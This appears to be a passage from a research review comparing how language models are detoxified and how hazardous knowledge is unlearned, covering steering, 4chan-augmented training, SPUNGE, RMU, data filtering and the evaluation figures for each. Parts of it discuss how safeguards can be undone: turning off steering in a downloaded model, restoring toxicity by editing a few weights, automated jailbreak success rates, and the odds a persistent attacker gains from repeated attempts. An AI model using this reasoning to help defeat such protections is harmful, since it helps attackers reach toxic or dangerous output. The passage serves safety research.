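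Now suppose that training on more toxic text separates slang from toxicity, moving slang to (0.28, 0.96). Toxicity's entanglement falls to 0.28, and the same steering does about a third as much damage to slang. But slang and medicine now have a cosine of 0.96. Three directions can't all stay far apart in two dimensions, so separating one feature can push others together.

Li, Chen and colleagues measured entanglement in a tiny model that had to represent 12 features with four-dimensional activations. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples of the rare features, the entanglement of those features dropped towards the average for the others, about 0.8.

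For a more realistic test, they trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum where abuse is common. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice, with different random seeds.

Toxicity became easier to detect inside the model. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the outputs of the attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. With 25% 4chan data, the classifiers' average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, but more heads had especially accurate classifiers. Those heads matter most because the steering method changes only the 30 best. The researchers didn't measure entanglement in these larger models, so the link between them and the tiny model is an inference.

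The next table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better. ToxiGen is a collection of toxic and harmless statements about 13 demographic groups.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
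| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan was less toxic than the one trained without it at every steering strength. Part of that advantage comes from steering damaging the 4chan-trained model more. Strong steering raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, an 84% increase in perplexity.

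A fairer comparison is between models with similar losses. On ToxiGen the 4chan model is still much less toxic, scoring 8.2 at a loss of 2.85 against the C4 model's 19.8 at 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts the same two settings give 14.3 and 13.3, so the advantage disappears. The best case for toxic data comes from weak steering, which brought the 4chan model's toxicity down to about the level that the C4 model reached with medium steering, at a lower loss.

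The effect also appeared after DPO, where the model trained only on C4 scored 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts and the one with 10% 4chan scored 13.0. Ordinary fine-tuning showed a much smaller difference, 28.0 against 25.8. Beyond 10% 4chan, steered toxicity began to rise again but stayed below that of the steered C4 model.

Longpre and colleagues reported in 2023, in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, that filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas. Li, Chen and colleagues later found likewise that toxicity detection improved steadily as they added text from 4chan.

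Their recipe makes sense only if the developer controls how people run the model. Without steering, the 4chan model scored 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 31.2 for the clean one. Anyone who downloaded it could turn off the steering and get the more toxic model. Detoxification through DPO may also be reversible, since Lee's team restored toxicity in GPT-2 by editing a few weights.

Training on extra unwanted text would be even worse for hazardous knowledge, because a model trained on more virology papers would have more facts for an attacker to recover. A similar approach can work if the developer deletes the knowledge before release, as with gradient routing. Exposure to unwanted text can therefore help with removing either toxicity or hazardous knowledge, as long as the developer reliably deals with what the model learned from it.

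### Can one unlearning method handle both?

*Split, Unlearn, Merge* (Kadhe, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) treats toxicity and hazardous knowledge as two cases of the same problem. Its procedure, SPUNGE, divides the forget set into parts, applies any chosen unlearning method to a separate copy of the model for each part, and merges the copies.

The toxic text was split into five parts by the group it attacked (women or Muslims, for example), and the hazardous-knowledge text was split into biology and cybersecurity. The merging step discards small parameter changes. Where copies of the model changed a parameter in opposite directions, it picks the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction.

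SPUNGE improved results on both targets, but the underlying methods did not carry over equally well. The table gives results for Zephyr-7B:

| Method | Toxic completions on ToxiGen | WMDP biology accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 63.6% |
| RMU | 14.6% | 31.3% |
| RMU with SPUNGE | 9.9% | 27.6% |
| Task-vector negation | 5.7% | Did not succeed |
| Task-vector negation with SPUNGE | 3.9% | Not tried |

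RMU removed most of the biology knowledge that the test measures but less than a third of the toxicity. Task-vector negation removed nearly three quarters of the toxicity, but in preliminary runs by Kadhe and colleagues, it couldn't remove hazardous knowledge without damaging general performance.

We would expect this pattern if toxicity is a propensity. Fine-tuning a model on abuse mainly makes it more likely to produce abuse, and subtracting that change makes it less likely to. Fine-tuning on virology papers may mainly make a model more likely to write like a virology paper. If so, subtracting that change would suppress the style but leave the facts the model learned in pretraining.

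The evidence is thin on both sides, though. The finding that negation fails comes from preliminary runs, and the researchers ran RMU on toxicity with settings chosen for hazardous knowledge. In their toxicity test, the forget set, the prompts and the classifier's training data also all came from a single source, ToxiGen.

Atil and colleagues argue directly against a single approach. Their modified RMU had cut toxicity by only 2–3%, compared with 6–24% for an objective designed for the purpose. That objective starts from classifiers that they trained to recognise toxic text from the activations at several layers. Each classifier gives a toxicity direction **w**_i for its layer *i*, and the forget loss is

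L_F = average over toxic texts of Σ (**a**_i · **w**_i)²

where **a**_i is the activation of the text's last token at layer *i*. If the activation is (3, 1) and the toxicity direction is (1, 0), the layer adds 3² = 9 to the loss. Moving the activation to (0, 1) brings that to 0 and leaves the second number alone. RMU would instead push the whole activation towards a random target, along with whatever it contained about the sentence's topic.

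The directions differed considerably between layers. In Llama 3.1, the directions for most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so a change aimed at one layer's direction would largely miss the others. The researchers therefore adjusted nine layers, three from each third of the model.

To compare methods, they multiplied a score for forgetting by a score for retained ability:

combined score = forgetting × (MMLU accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

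The second factor, retained ability, counts as 0 if MMLU accuracy is below the 25% expected from guessing. For toxicity, forgetting is 1 minus the toxicity rate. For hazardous knowledge, it depends on WMDP accuracy, also corrected for guessing. A model that has unlearned nothing and scores 60% on WMDP and 65% on MMLU gets about 0.53 for both forgetting and retained ability, so its combined score, the product of the two, is 0.28. If unlearning lowered WMDP accuracy to 25% and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, the combined score would rise to 0.53.

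The table gives the combined scores. "New" means the modified RMU for hazardous knowledge and the layered objective for toxicity.

| Model | WMDP: original | WMDP: RMU | WMDP: new | Toxicity: original | Toxicity: RMU | Toxicity: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
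| Olmo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The 0.00 for Llama almost certainly means that unlearning wrecked the model. The combined score is a product, and its forgetting factor would be zero only if Llama answered every WMDP question correctly, so Llama's MMLU accuracy must have fallen to about chance. The combined score usefully penalises a method that works by destroying the model, but it can't show whether the method also removed the hazardous knowledge. Adaptive RMU, another variant of the method, also scored 0.00 on Mistral.

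The layered objective had the best toxicity score on all four models, but it beat the original model by more than 0.03 only on Llama. RMU never improved on the original model's score.

This doesn't settle whether toxicity and hazardous knowledge differ in kind, because the layered objective had two advantages unrelated to style or facts. It used classifiers trained on human judgments of toxicity, while RMU aims at a random target. It also worked on nine layers. When Atil and colleagues varied the layers on Llama, changing only one or two left toxicity near its original level, so RMU may have done badly partly because its loss is computed at a single layer. A stronger test would also run the layered objective on hazardous biology, which they don't report doing.

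They also cite Du and colleagues, who found in 2025 that training a model to follow instructions leaves the places where it stores facts mostly unchanged but substantially changes the directions linked to refusing. But toxicity doesn't fit neatly with refusal, because DPO left the toxic value vectors in GPT-2 almost intact.

A simpler difference, how early the unwanted content can be recognised, may matter more in practice. Someone who asks a virology question has already mentioned the subject, so RMU can disrupt the model before it begins to answer. But an insult can follow a harmless opening, and the model has already written part of the insult by the time the text is recognisably toxic.

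### Toxicity takes knowledge, and hazardous work takes skill

A model needs knowledge to recognise toxicity, and some of the same knowledge to produce its less obvious kinds. For example, filtering made Welbl's toxicity classifier slightly less accurate. Someone who has never seen a particular slur, or a number that extremists use as a code, can't understand it or use it on purpose. These are facts about language, and a model could learn the rare ones from very few documents. By O'Brien's reasoning, a filter should be able to durably keep them out of the model, though the model could still be rude in plainer words.

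Hazardous ability includes more than facts. For example, a program might receive a message along with a number giving the message's length, and use the number without checking it. A good programmer who knows how memory works can see, without having read about attacks, that a false number might make the program read or write the wrong part of its memory. A filter that removed every page about hacking but kept ordinary programming lessons would leave that ability largely in place.

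Biology has the same problem if, as Barez and colleagues warn, a capable model can work out the knowledge it has lost. WMDP mostly measures recall, so filtering may look more complete on that test than it would on a task that requires reasoning. The hypothesis therefore applies better to hazardous facts than to hazardous ability as a whole, and probably better to biology than to cybersecurity.

O'Brien's account also combines two properties that don't always occur together. It says knowledge resists recovery because it is precise and because it comes from few documents. The boiling point of water is precise, but it appears in so many documents that no reasonable filter could remove it. A filter could remove most examples of one small forum's writing style, which is imprecise, because they appear in few places.

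The number of documents can't be the whole explanation, because clear examples of either target made up less than 1% of the documents in Welbl's and O'Brien's corpora. Toxicity probably differs in how much of it a model can reconstruct from the other 99%. If so, the useful question about any target is how easily a model could produce it from the remaining material, which is a matter of degree.

### Did the filtering studies test the same thing?

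The filtering experiments don't amount to a controlled comparison between toxicity and hazardous knowledge, because almost everything about them differs:

| Experiment | Largest model | Change to the training data | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, main experiment | 6.9 billion parameters | Removed biology close to weapons | Biology answers after retraining on biology papers |
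| O'Brien and colleagues, Maini's models | 1.7 billion | Removed toxic and harmful text | Compliance with harmful requests under several attacks |
| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Removed, rewrote or labelled harmful text | Compliance after fine-tuning on mathematics |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | 1 billion | Added toxic text | Toxicity after steering, prompting or further training |

The training differed too. O'Brien's models were trained on 550 billion tokens, while those of Li, Chen and colleagues were trained on no more than 26 billion. Maini's models had learned to follow instructions and refuse, whereas O'Brien's biology models had no formal instruction training.

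None of these experiments took a model trained on toxicity-filtered data, retrained it on abusive text and measured how quickly it became toxic. That would be the closest equivalent to the biology test, and Welbl's team didn't run it in 2021 either. The claim that filtering gives no lasting protection against toxicity therefore relies on evidence about compliance and the reasonable expectation that rudeness is easy to learn.

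A fair test would use one corpus and one model design, removing toxic text for one model, hazardous biology for another and a random selection of the same size for a third. Researchers would then retrain each model on increasing amounts of the text it had missed, comparing it at each step with an unfiltered model given the same retraining. If the toxicity gap closed after a few hundred examples and the biology gap lasted for millions of tokens, the hypothesis would have strong support. Li, Chen and colleagues came closest to this control by holding the clean text constant, but they studied only toxicity.

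### Definitions, users and failures

The two efforts also differ in who decides what counts as harmful, which has nothing to do with how models store things. Toxicity depends on readers, and readers disagree. Even teams using the same ratings can set different thresholds. When testing whether models could detect toxicity, Li, Chen and colleagues counted ToxiGen statements as toxic if their average rating was above 2.5, while Kadhe's team chose statements with an average of at least 3 for unlearning.

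Specialists define hazardous knowledge, and they can give reasons that don't depend on anybody's feelings, but they still have to make judgments about the large grey area of dual-use material. O'Brien's team used a language model to label some documents, instructing it to treat borderline cases as hazardous and to lean towards that label for technical text about COVID. That is a defensible choice for a safety filter, but an epidemiologist might label some of those documents differently. The team avoided most of the difficulty by taking WMDP as its target, and it acknowledges that a real product would need more careful boundaries.

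Mistakes in the two definitions also harm different people. A toxicity filter that misclassifies a dialect harms its speakers, who may have had no say in the labels. An overly broad biology filter mostly harms students and professionals, who can at least explain to the developer what they need.

The typical user is also different. Someone who wants abusive text can write it without help, so a model mainly adds speed and volume. The extra speed and volume matter for organised harassment, but giving a novice hazardous knowledge that takes years to acquire is a different kind of help.

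Later detoxification research has also started to consider determined users. Li, Chen and colleagues attacked their models with an automated search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time, whether or not the model was trained on 4chan data. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the model trained without 4chan data and 38.5% against the one trained with 10% 4chan data. With 200 prompts, the difference between those two rates could be chance. Steering clearly helped, but a defence that fails more than a third of the time would be no use against someone looking for a weapon.

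Occasional failures therefore have different consequences in the two cases. If a chatbot writes 10 million replies and 0.1% are abusive, 10,000 people may see an insult. Reducing the rate to 0.01% spares 9,000 of them, so the harm falls roughly in proportion to the rate, even if it never reaches zero.

A persistent attacker can try many times. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of producing a dangerous answer, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. If the rate falls to 0.1%, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts for the same chance. A company might close an account that sends that many suspicious requests to its servers. With a downloaded model, the attacker needs only time, and one dangerous answer is enough if the attacker can share it.

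But a single correct answer is seldom enough to cause mass harm. If a procedure has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it gets the whole procedure right only about 1% of the time. An expert could spot the errors, but a novice, whom the model would help most, usually couldn't. A model's unreliability can therefore still be an obstacle to mass harm, whereas an insult does damage even if the rest of the reply is nonsense.
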